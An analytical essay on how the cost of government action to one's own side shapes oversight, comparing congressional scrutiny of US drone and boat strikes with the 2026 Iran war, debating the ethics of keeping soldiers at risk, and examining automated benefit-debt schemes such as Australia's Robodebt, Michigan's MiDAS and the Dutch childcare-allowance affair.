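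The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Trump did not ask Congress for authorization. Unlike the drone campaign, this war placed a heavy burden on Americans. By late September it had killed 18 American service members and wounded more than 800, and 50,000 service members were still in the region, according to ABC News' *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran war cost tens of billions and strained US weapons supply* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's watchdog estimated the war's cost at tens of billions of dollars. The Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil, remained largely closed, and fuel prices rose, so even voters who knew nobody in the military could feel the effects.

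Congress was nevertheless slow to investigate. NOTUS, a Washington news site, found that the committees responsible for the war held no public hearings on it in the first six weeks, though officials gave closed briefings. Republican committee chairs in the Senate held six hearings in the two and a half months after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although the president was also a Republican. The Senate had also held at least nine hearings on Iraq before the invasion.

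NOTUS suggests that the difference came from how each war started. Bush had sought votes from both parties, so both were answerable for the result. The Iran war looked from the start like a Republican war, and Republicans had little to gain by examining it in public. This supports party loyalty as an explanation more strongly than anything in the record on drones. It also shows that a country's own losses do not guarantee a hearing.

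Democrats instead forced votes on resolutions to end the war. In the first ten weeks, the Senate rejected six and the House two (Scott Anderson, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, 2026). Support then grew a little. On 19 May the Senate agreed to bring a resolution out of committee, while a similar measure failed on a tied vote in the House (Brookings, *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, 2026). The House passed a measure in early June, and the Senate adopted it on 23 June.

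| Date in 2026 | Chamber | To end the war | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House | 213 | 214 |
| 30 April | Senate | 47 | 50 |
| 23 June | Senate | 50 | 48 |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 |
| 23 July | Senate | 47 | 49 |
| 15 September | House | 220 | 204 |
| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 |

The June vote was the first time since the War Powers Resolution became law in 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces from hostilities (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026). But the vote was less bold than this suggests. Two Republican senators were absent, and the measure, a concurrent resolution, was probably not binding. Trump had also announced a preliminary peace agreement eight days earlier (The New York Times, *The costs of the Iran war*, 2026) and said he had already ended the war. The White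 House said the vote had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026).

In July Trump declared the ceasefire over. The House voted again to stop the war, but the Senate narrowly refused. Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) describes the House debate. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, read out the names of 18 dead service members and argued that belittling the mission would demean their service. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said they had died in an illegal war that Americans did not want. Both men paid attention to the deaths, but this did not bring them closer to agreeing about the war.

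Fuel prices had a similarly limited effect. In September Senator Jon Husted, a Republican in a close election, said the war should end quickly to lower petrol prices, then voted against the resolution to end it. The resolution failed by one vote. An absent Democrat could have tied the vote, but Vance could then have broken the tie, as DeCamp (2026) points out in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*.

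Senate support for the Iran war-powers resolution did not rise steadily with American losses, which suggests that the losses were not driving the votes. It went from 47 votes to 50, then to 47, 49 and 48. IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026) reports that in November Senator Tammy Baldwin put the toll at 23 American deaths and at least $47 billion, yet the resolution got one vote fewer than in September. The House moved more steadily against the war, but only by a few votes.

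Two Republican senators who changed sides gave other reasons. Susan Collins first supported a resolution on 30 April because the legal deadline for ending the war was about to pass. Thom Tillis had given the administration 60 days from July to convince him that the war was on track, and said officials contacted him only in the last week or so. He supported the September resolution to make them engage with Congress. Perhaps neither would have cared about deadlines or briefings in a war that took no lives and no money. But their explanations suggest that a deadline by which members expect an answer can prompt scrutiny even when a rising death toll does not.

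### Iran and the boats side by side

The October 2025 attempt to bring a resolution against the boat strikes to the Senate floor failed by 48 votes to 51. The Iran resolution failed by the same vote in November 2026, even though the Iran war had killed 23 Americans and raised prices across the country, while no American had died in combat in the boat campaign. One more Republican, Collins, voted against the Iran war, but one Democrat, Chris Murphy, was absent.

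American losses seem to have led Congress to vote on the Iran war more often. By November the Senate had voted on it 15 times in less than nine months, far more often than on the boat strikes. The House narrowly rejected a measure against the boat strikes but passed three against the Iran war. The losses may also have won over a few members, without doing much to change the party divide.

The record on hearings fits the cost explanation less well. Both chambers began inquiries into the first boat strike, so some members responded to harm to people who could not vote for them. The far more expensive operation in Iran went six weeks without a public hearing.

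No vote ended either campaign. The administration did not change its strategy in Iran after the June resolution, and the boat strikes continued too. Common Dreams' *As Trump Resumes Boat Strikes* (2026) reported that at the end of August Amnesty International USA again called on Congress to stop them. On 1 December, in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, retired Coast Guard admiral Melissa Bert (2026) was still urging members to use the annual defence bill to stop the strikes.

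The difference in cost may matter more than the difference in casualties. Anderson wrote in May that the administration was expected to request nearly $100 billion for the Iran war, and argued that such requests give Congress its best chance to impose conditions. In November two House Democrats said they would oppose any funding package that did not forbid offensive operations in Iran. A few drones attacking small boats presumably cost far too little to require a separate request. If so, the expense of the Iran war gave Congress a chance to say no that the boat strikes did not, even if members had not yet taken it.

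The comparison cannot show which of the Iran war's burdens on the United States mattered, or whether something else did. The war was with a large state and disrupted the world's energy supply, so it would have attracted attention even if no American had died. It also came just before an election, when Republicans had to worry about fuel prices. Secrecy is also hard to compare, because Trump announced the boat strikes but his administration withheld much of the evidence and legal reasoning for them.

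Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, so party loyalty will be less useful to Trump on both the Iran war and the boat strikes. They have promised to keep trying to end the war. The low-cost explanation will look stronger than it does now if they investigate the war thoroughly but neglect the boat strikes. If they investigate both, party loyalty will have been the greater obstacle to oversight.

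## Should a cost be kept because it makes people pay attention?

Even if Congress would have examined drone strikes much more closely had pilots been dying in them, it would not follow that the United States should have sent pilots. People can agree that danger to soldiers makes legislators pay closer attention and still disagree about whether it is morally acceptable to keep soldiers in danger for that purpose.

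### The worry about risk-free force

*Drone Warfare* (2014), by Sarah Kreps and the philosopher John Kaag, begins with how drones undermine political accountability, according to Technology and Society's *Book Review*. Kaag also spoke at Harvard that year on the moral hazard of drones. According to a journalist's paraphrases of the talk, collected in the blog post *Drones Are Too Easy* (Daughter Number Three, 2014), Kaag thought a drone was not different in kind from a sniper but made people more likely to choose military action as a first resort.

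Rosa Brooks, a law professor who had recently worked at the Pentagon, told the Senate in April 2013 that drones reduce the perceived drawbacks of using force in three ways (Brooks 2013, *The Constitutional and Counterterrorism Implications of Targeted Killing*). They are cheaper to buy, at about $28 million for a Reaper in 2011 compared with $150 million for an F-22 fighter. They carry less political risk at home, because the Americans who carry out the strike are in no immediate danger. They also weigh less on the country's conscience and do less harm to its reputation, because they kill fewer civilians by accident.

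Brooks did not think any of this was bad in itself, and remarked that nobody would take away soldiers' body armour to make a fight fairer. But she argued that when force seems to have fewer drawbacks, officials are tempted to use it more often and less wisely. She pointed out that the strikes had begun with a few senior al-Qaeda figures and spread to lower-ranking militants in more countries. That fits her argument, although the government may also have been running out of senior targets. Brooks later explained in *Cross-Border Targeted Killings* that she was concerned about the expanded killing, not the drone itself.

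If Brooks is right about accidental deaths, even a weapon that spares foreign civilians can make force too tempting. In *Humane* (2021), the historian Samuel Moyn similarly argues that as the United States made its wars less brutal, Americans found them easier to tolerate, and arguments about how to fight displaced arguments about whether to fight at all. Less brutal wars can therefore last longer. *But Is It Good Enough*, an article on the ethics of limited force, calls the book arguably the most powerful critique of it. The drone campaign fits Moyn's account fairly well, since officials and congressional committees examined individual strikes more closely than the campaign as a whole.

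David Cortright, a peace researcher, wrote that "any development that makes war appear to be easier or cheaper is deeply troubling". Brookings' *Drones Are a Challenge and an Opportunity* quotes this line in order to dispute it. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), Cortright answered that he did not object to keeping troops safer, only to weakening the constraints on force. But if keeping troops safer weakens those constraints, critics like him have to give up some of that safety or find another constraint.

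### How far the argument reaches

Ord (2014), in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria*, restates the worry in terms of supply and demand. A country will probably fight more wars when they cost it less. How many more depends on the elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of wars divided by the percentage change in their cost. Ord notes that elasticities are typically between zero and one, ignoring the minus sign.

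With elasticities in that range, a weapon that reduces a country's own losses can increase the total harm to outsiders. Suppose a country loses *c* lives in each war and the number of wars it fights is proportional to 1/*c*ᵉ, where *e* is the elasticity. Its total losses are then proportional to *c*¹⁻ᵉ, which falls as *c* falls. But if each war does the same harm *h* to outsiders, the total harm to them is proportional to *h*/*c*ᵉ, which rises. With *e* = 0.5, a weapon that cuts the country's losses per war to a quarter doubles the number of wars, so the country's total losses halve and the harm to outsiders doubles. The weapon would have to halve the harm that each war does to outsiders to leave them no worse off.

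Ord doesn't think this is conclusive. Some wars may be worth fighting, such as an intervention to stop the genocide in Rwanda, and cheaper force would make such wars more likely. The advantage may also disappear once other countries have the same weapon.

The same reasoning applies beyond drones. Ambulances and blood transfusions also save soldiers' lives, which makes war easier to accept and presumably leads to more of it. The draft has the opposite effect because it puts voters' and politicians' children in danger. Ord also cites George Orwell, who argued during the Second World War that sparing civilians helped make modern war possible, since people would not support a war they had to suffer themselves.

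Bradley Strawser, a philosopher who defends drones, has suggested that an argument with such sweeping implications must be wrong. Ord thinks the argument is good and is a reason to question even the overall value of battlefield medicine. But hardly anyone would let wounded soldiers bleed to death to make voters think harder about the next war, and the reasons for refusing to do that are also reasons for using drones.

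### Is there a right amount of force?

In *Efficiency in Bello and Ad Bellum* (2012), law professor Kenneth Anderson disputes the argument that soldiers should be kept in danger because safe weapons lead to too much force. He replies that force that is easier to use is not necessarily too easy to use. He points out that there can be too much force only if there is a right amount, and argues that the idea of a right amount makes no sense in war.

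Anderson's argument, set out at length in a conference draft, *A Tension Between Efficiencies of Jus in Bello and Jus Ad Bellum* (2011), depends on a comparison with economics. If smoke from a factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door, both owners can express their losses in dollars and work out how much smoke leaves them best off together. Two sides in a war have no such common measure, because one side's victory is the other's defeat and they disagree about who deserves to win. Anderson concludes that each use of force must instead be judged by whether its cause is just.

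This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know the ideal number of strikes. It also counts against relying on danger to restrain governments, because nobody knows whether a frightened government uses the right amount of force. It might well use too little to stop a genocide.

But critics of drones can argue, without naming an ideal number of strikes, that a government carries out more strikes that fail Anderson's own test when nobody is paying attention. A strike that kills the wrong man is a mistake even by the standards of the people who ordered it. Anderson also concedes much of what the critics want by accepting that people may consider how easy force has become when they judge whether they are being objective about their own cause.

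### Would danger lead to better decisions?

Putting soldiers in danger might make leaders more careful about whether to attack but make the attack itself worse. Anderson notes that a team of soldiers at a target may feel great pressure to act, even in poor conditions, because sending another team later would be hard. A drone crew can wait, so keeping soldiers in danger could increase the harm to the outsiders whom better oversight is supposed to protect.

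The terrorism scholar Daniel Byman makes a broader case for drones in Brookings' *Why Drones Work*. He credits them with killing about 3,300 militants in Pakistan and Yemen under Obama, including more than 50 senior leaders, and with making it hard for the survivors to communicate or train recruits. He also thinks the alternatives are worse. Raids can lead to firefights that kill soldiers and bystanders, and allied forces in Pakistan and Yemen were known to torture prisoners and bomb civilian areas. In December 2009, American cruise missiles aimed at a suspected training camp in Yemen killed more than 30 people, mostly women and children. Byman argues that a drone's cameras would probably have shown the women and children in time to call off the attack.

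Such comparisons assume that the United States would have attacked anyway. Andresen argues in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table* that this is usually false, and that drones put more civilians at risk because governments use them in populated areas where they could not have used any other weapon. The Washington Examiner essay *Drones and the epoch of one-click wars* agrees that the alternative to a drone strike is often peace. It suggests that without drones, the United States would probably have carried out some raids and air strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, but far fewer.

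Byman is persuasive about strikes that would have happened anyway, and Andresen's objection applies to the rest. Nobody knows how many strikes belong in each group. Byman also warns that drones are so easy to use that they could make American intervention too common, so he disagrees with the critics less than he first appears to.

### Using soldiers to send a message

Even if danger did lead to better decisions, it might be wrong to expose soldiers to it for that reason. Under Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, someone who orders a person to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to a deadly risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), he sees drones as another step in a long history of protecting soldiers by moving them further from their enemies.

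Anderson and Waxman argue in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that withholding protection from soldiers or civilians to keep leaders from going to war too often treats those people as "hostages, mere means to pressure political leaders".

*Deadly Drones, Killer Trollies* (Blog of the APA, 2022) describes two cases that philosophers often compare to explain what is wrong with using people in this way. Many people think a driver may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. A common explanation is that the surgeon needs the patient's death, or at least his body, while the driver doesn't need anyone to be on the other track.

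A general who sends infantry to capture a hill is like the driver. The general needs the soldiers but not the danger, and would be glad if nobody fired at them. But someone who sends soldiers so that Congress will worry about them needs them to be in danger, because the plan fails if everybody knows they are safe.

Soldiers agreed to the risks of carrying out missions, but that agreement doesn't cover risks a commander adds to influence politicians. At the conference Anderson attended, a law student said that drones pushed the disincentive to use force below its "efficient level". Another student, shaking with anger, asked how he could treat the risk to soldiers as an amount to turn up or down.

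### A strike, a drone and a pilot

Suppose American intelligence has found a man who is about to bomb a crowded market. He is alone in an isolated house, nobody can reach him in time to arrest him, and a drone would hit him as accurately as a crewed aircraft. An official proposes sending the crewed aircraft because Congress has been ignoring drone strikes, even though the pilot would have a one per cent chance of dying.

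A committee that examined this strike would approve it, so putting the pilot in danger would not improve the decision. The official might reply that the danger would improve other decisions. If every strike put a pilot at risk, presidents would order fewer, and some of the strikes they gave up would have been mistakes. If such a rule killed one pilot a year and saved fifty bystanders, people who judge rules by their results would find it hard to dismiss. Even Strawser's principle might allow the rule if good oversight were part of the goal and there were no safer way to achieve it.

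The official therefore has to show that nothing safer would get Congress's attention. That will be difficult, because someone willing to risk a pilot's life for that attention could send Congress the file instead.

Scrutiny matters much more if nobody knows the man's name and analysts have picked him out because he behaves like a militant. Strawser's principle applies only if the goal is good, so it no longer gives a reason to use the drone, but it gives no reason to send a pilot either. If the evidence is too weak, nobody should attack the man, and sending a pilot would endanger two people instead of one.

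Danger to the pilot also leads people to ask the wrong question, which is whether the target is worth the pilot's life. The answer doesn't establish whether the target is the right man or who else is in the house. People might reject a well-founded strike on a minor militant who is alone, and accept one on a senior commander surrounded by children.

Getting people's attention with a tax instead of a risk to a pilot's life removes most of the moral problem. A tax that covers the cost of a strike adds little to what the public would owe anyway, since borrowing only postpones the bill. If the tax exceeded the cost, the government could spend the surplus on something useful, whereas a pilot's death is simply a loss. The *Washington Examiner* essay proposes that Congress pay for each year's wars with a tax increase or cuts elsewhere, but says this would do little to inhibit drone strikes because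 they are too cheap. It estimates that even the bombing of Libya in 2011 cost only about $2 billion, or roughly $6 for each American.

A required form could be a better way to make officials pay attention than risking pilots' lives. An official would have to write down who the target is, what the evidence is, who else might die and what would happen without a strike, and a committee would have to reply. This would take a few hours and hurt nobody, unless the delay let a real bomber escape. The form would also cover the things that make a strike right or wrong. But people can fill in a form without thinking and file it without reading it, while a pilot's death is very hard to ignore. A form will therefore work only if leaving it unread has a consequence, such as preventing the strike.

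The cases suggest that the critics are right to value the attention that danger attracts, but would be wrong to conclude that anyone should preserve the danger. Keeping a harm because it attracts attention uses the person who suffers it as a means of alerting others, and is hard to justify when a harmless procedure could do the same. Designers can also aim such a procedure at harm to outsiders, which danger to soldiers reveals only by chance.

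Critics of drones could answer that harmless procedures would be hard to enact, since the legislators who ignore the strikes would have to adopt them. A rule requiring pilots would face the same difficulty. Still, people who defend drones can't dismiss the loss of scrutiny merely by pointing out that something could replace it, because a procedure protects no one until legislators adopt it.

### Does cheap action deserve less attention?

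Perhaps nothing needs replacing, and overseers are right to spend their limited time on more costly actions.

Let *C* be the loss that a mistaken action would cause on the overseer's own side, *H* the harm it would do to outsiders, *p* the chance that a review would prevent it, and *r* the resources a review uses. The review is worth doing when *p*(*C* + *H*) is greater than *r*. When technology reduces *C* to zero, the review is still worth doing if *pH* is greater than *r*. But an overseer who considers only her own side will stop reviewing regardless, because *pC* is now zero.

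Suppose a review costs $200 and has a 5 per cent chance of preventing a strike that would mistakenly destroy a farmer's $10,000 house. The review is worth $500 to the farmer and nothing to the side carrying out the strike. Skipping it leaves the overseer $200 better off only because the farmer bears the loss.

Low cost can also mislead overseers about their own side's interests. The *Washington Examiner* essay observes that the first harm from drone strikes is "dead people whose families can't vote", while the later harm is resentment that may produce new enemies.

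Actions that each do little harm may deserve attention when there are many of them. If a mistake costs an outsider $100, a review with a 5 per cent chance of preventing it is worth only $5, so spending $200 on that review would be wasteful. But if one faulty rule would cause 10,000 such mistakes, a review with a 5 per cent chance of catching the fault is worth $50,000. The overseer should therefore examine the rule rather than each case.

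## Automated decisions about debts and benefits

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used one faulty rule to claim debts from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients. No soldiers were at risk, but automation removed the staff time that had limited how many people the government could pursue. The hours an investigator spent on each file had also been the main safeguard against claiming money from someone who did not owe it.

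Australians call the scheme Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the commission's overview. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) covers the full report chapter by chapter.

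### How averaging produced a debt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Claimants reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments. Employers separately told the tax office how much they had paid each worker, often specifying only the financial year. Under Robodebt, a computer compared the two records, and if they differed, the department told the claimant to explain the difference online. If the claimant did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the computer divided the pay evenly among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

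Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (simplified figures, in Australian dollars). A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no earnings and receives $6,500 in benefits.

Her annual pay is $26,000, so averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. At that income her benefit would fall by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450, leaving $50. The department therefore concludes that it overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850. With the 10 per cent penalty that it routinely added, the department claims $6,435 from her, which is almost everything she received, although she owes nothing.

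Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, describes someone who worked full-time for six months and then became a student, and whose pay the department averaged over the whole year. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady pay, and in 2014 about 53 per cent of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods. The department had reason to know that averaging could give wrong answers. In its own analysis that year, just over 95 per cent of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand, though some may have differed only slightly.

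### What the investigators had done

The department had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to open a file. Each year its staff chose about 20,000 cases with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file and contacted the claimant to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department raised debts only after these checks.

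From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week. That was roughly fifty times the old rate of reviews, though the comparison is inexact because a notice only begins a review. The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. At the old rate, staff would have needed 43 years to review them.

The cost of staff time had also influenced whom the department pursued. A $400 review with a one-in-five chance of recovering $1,000 loses money on average. If a notice costs $2, nearly every mismatch is worth pursuing for the department, although the recipient still has to spend hours looking for old payslips. The commission thought the 20,000 cases a year had probably already yielded most of the money people really owed.

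Robodebt also moved the burden of proof from investigators to claimants, who now had to prove that they did not owe a debt, for periods up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and many letters went to old addresses. About 60 per cent of the people in a 2015 pilot never responded. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

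These figures strongly support the fourth premise, that actors act more often, or with worse results, when scrutiny falls. The department did both, and an investigator would often have closed the additional cases after a phone call.

But putting a person back into the process did not restore the check, which protects claimants only if staff have the time and permission to investigate. Staff applied the averaging rule by hand in 2015, before the online system was ready. In early 2017 the minister required a manual step before the department could raise an averaged debt, yet averaging still played a part in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debts over the next three financial years. A whistle-blower had complained that officers "are not allowed to check the results" against evidence people had already supplied, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

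### A saving meets little resistance

The government had to approve Robodebt before it began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, received a briefing saying that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

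The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, including Morrison. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the cabinet proposal. It also found that a deputy secretary at Social Services had engaged in corrupt conduct in relation to a later investigation, and it cleared the other four. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either official to prosecutors because too little of the evidence would have been admissible in a criminal trial.

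Deception was probably easier because the proposal was supposed to bring in money. To review 866,857 cases by hand, the department would have had to ask for many more investigators, and somebody would probably have asked whether the debts were worth the wages. Automation removed that request, and Robodebt reached the committee as part of a package that would save $1.7 billion over five years, and as one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio. Finn Pratt, who then ran Social Services, told the royal commission that ministers chose among savings partly by considering whether they were "worth the political pain".

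### After the alarm

In December 2016, about three months after the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, many stories about false debts appeared in newspapers and on social media. Some people had first heard of their debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, to explain why averaging produced wrong results. By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families thought the scheme had contributed.

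Tudge fixed some of the technical problems but kept income averaging. He also used claimants' information in the media to discourage criticism, which the royal commission called an abuse of power. Fire-alarm oversight relies on people complaining, and they may be less willing to do so if a minister might discuss their benefits in a newspaper.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry in early 2017 that covered, among other things, whether Robodebt followed the law. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice and supplied only a new opinion, which supported averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman's office asked about earlier advice, the department handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since adjusted its plans. In April the Ombudsman published a report that criticised many technical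 faults but concluded that the software's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Ministers cited the report against their critics for years.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the deputy secretary had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. But the Ombudsman's office had both legal opinions by 1 March 2017 and could see that they disagreed. It accepted an explanation that the royal commission thought made no sense. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a section questioning the scheme's legality but removed it after the head of Human Services objected. The Ombudsman was therefore paying attention and had some of the relevant information, but trusted the department too much.

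Claimants could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Other members reached similar conclusions. A lawyer at Human Services found no legal error in Carney's ruling, so the department did not appeal. It obeyed such rulings in the individual cases but kept averaging other people's income. An appeal by the department would have brought the question into public view, but the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants couldn't easily learn about them.

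In August 2018 the private law firm Clayton Utz gave the same warning, telling Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department paid the firm's bill but never had the opinion finalised, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

A Senate committee criticised Robodebt in 2017, but ministers used the Ombudsman's report to reject the committee's findings. A second inquiry published five interim reports and then a final one, *Accountability and justice* (Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs), whose full title includes a call for a royal commission. The final report has a section on "the deliberate withholding of information". In the extracts that barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces, witnesses said that the department's letters did not explain their debts and that staff could not explain them either. One witness felt so worn down that they paid the full amount.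 People who pay a false debt to end the matter are harmed, but they stop alerting others to the error.

### How the courts ended it

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a claimant, asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the debt. The department recalculated it as zero rather than defend averaging in court or admit that it was wrong. It hoped to end the case without a ruling.

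Deanna Amato brought a second case in June 2019. In September the solicitor-general, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady wage. The government then settled with Amato and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, nearly three years after the first wave of complaints.

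Victims began a class action on the day of the announcement. In 2020, the government agreed to repay about $746 million to 381,000 people and to cancel others' unpaid debts. It settled the class action that November, and in 2021 a judge approved a payment of about $112 million.

The royal commission, which a new government set up in 2022, then published thousands of documents, many of which had not been available to the victims' lawyers. Two victims sought to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, announced that the government would pay another $475 million in compensation (*Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). Justice Beach approved the agreement in June 2026 (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). Garbutt-Young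 reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants would share the money.

### Attention, information or power?

Robodebt received little attention until the end of 2016. The pilot had shown that most people would not respond, but a written briefing on its results apparently never reached the head of the department. Staff raised concerns, while senior managers measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved. The third premise, that scrutiny falls when automation removes costs to the side using it, describes this period reasonably well.

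Over the next three years, journalists, charities, senators, the Ombudsman and the tribunal were all looking at the scheme. The Ombudsman lacked reliable information and the will to press for it. The tribunal had understood the legal problem but could correct only one debt at a time. The senators could criticise the scheme but not stop it. The Federal Court could settle the question for everyone, but it needed a claimant willing to sue, and the government could try to end each case by cancelling the debt.

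People on welfare, unlike the victims of drone strikes, could also vote, speak to journalists and appeal to a tribunal. Yet many politicians encouraged the public to think of them as cheats. The commission found that ministers blurred the difference between fraud, which was very rare, and honest mistakes in reporting irregular pay. Overseers can hear complaints and still discount them if they distrust the people complaining.

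The government's financial interest probably made it slower to act on what it heard. While members of Congress simply had little reason to look into drone strikes, Australian ministers had a reason to avoid looking closely at Robodebt. They had already budgeted for the savings, which eventually came to $4.8 billion on paper. Admitting that averaging was unlawful would have meant giving up that money, and later paying much of it back. Overseers may find it harder to scrutinise an action that makes money for their own side than one that merely does their side no harm.

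The scheme never made these profits. So many people struggled with the website that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to help them. The commission estimated that between 2014–15 and 2021–22 the scheme saved $406 million and cost $971 million, a net loss of $565 million. The new settlement could add up to $548.5 million to this loss, including legal and administrative costs.

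This complicates the second premise, that automation removes own-side costs. In Robodebt, automation only postponed those costs, and taxpayers paid most of them under a later government. Even someone who cared only about public money would have had good reason to stop the scheme. The early estimates obscured this because they treated every mismatch as a likely debt and assumed the work would need few staff.

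### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan had already made a similar mistake. In October 2013 its unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a US$47 million computer system for detecting fraud in benefit claims. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) explains that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. A state audit had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. Michigan cut about a third of the agency's staff around the time MiDAS arrived.

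MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual pay. The agency sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest.

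Fraud findings rose immediately. Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) reported that the state had wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of fraud, with an error rate of 93 per cent. A later review covered more than 62,000 people who had not appealed their fraud penalties. According to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), the agency reversed about 44,000 of those cases, and prosecutors had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before.

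The review shows that an overseer can infer little from a lack of complaints. None of these people had appealed, yet about 70 per cent of them should not have received a penalty. Employees also seem to have done better than the computer, though they still made many errors. The agency found errors in about 85 per cent of the cases that MiDAS had decided alone and in 44 per cent of those in which an employee had taken some part.

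Penalties also brought in money. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the fund that received them grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature should have questioned the penalties, but that December it took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget, in the same week that news of the false accusations was spreading.

An approaching audit may have prompted the agency to change its practice sooner than the legislature did. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the agency began having employees review fraud findings before issuing them in the run-up to a highly critical report by the state's auditor general in 2016. That was nearly two years after MiDAS began, and claimants had already sued, so the audit may not have been the only reason. The auditor found that only 8 per cent of the fraud findings survived appeal,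 according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

The legislature changed the law at the end of 2017, four years after the system started. The courts took longer. Victims began a class action in 2015, and the state argued for years that they had sued too late and could not claim damages. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages in 2022, and a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in 2024.

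Auditors kept looking for money that the agency had failed to keep or collect. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reported that a later state audit had found more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims during the pandemic, and penalties that were too low. One audit had now faulted the agency for punishing too many people and two had faulted it for punishing too few, which gave it some reason to think that leniency was the greater risk.

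### A parliament that asked for severity

In the Netherlands, overseers in parliament demanded harsher enforcement before the harm became public. In 2013 a television programme showed that Bulgarian gangs had been registering people at Dutch addresses to claim benefits they were not entitled to. Members of parliament were furious with the responsible minister and wanted the tax authority, which paid the benefits, to be much stricter.

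The authority pursued thousands of parents who received a childcare allowance. It used software to score applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. An official then examined the high-scoring applications but received no explanation of why the software had selected them.

The most destructive rule came from the tax authority's interpretation of the law, not from software. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill had to return the whole year's allowance. A parent who was €500 short might owe €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this rule until October 2019. In 2017 the national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of 232 families, but the government did little until two persistent members of parliament and several journalists took up the case. A parliamentary inquiry concluded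 in December 2020 that ministers, officials, legislators and judges had all contributed to the injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

The Dutch affair is therefore a poor example of automation escaping notice, because people made and applied the rule and judges approved it. It is a much better example of the first premise, that losses to one's own side draw scrutiny. Parliament reacted almost at once to fraud, which costs taxpayers money, but took years to give the parents' losses the same attention.

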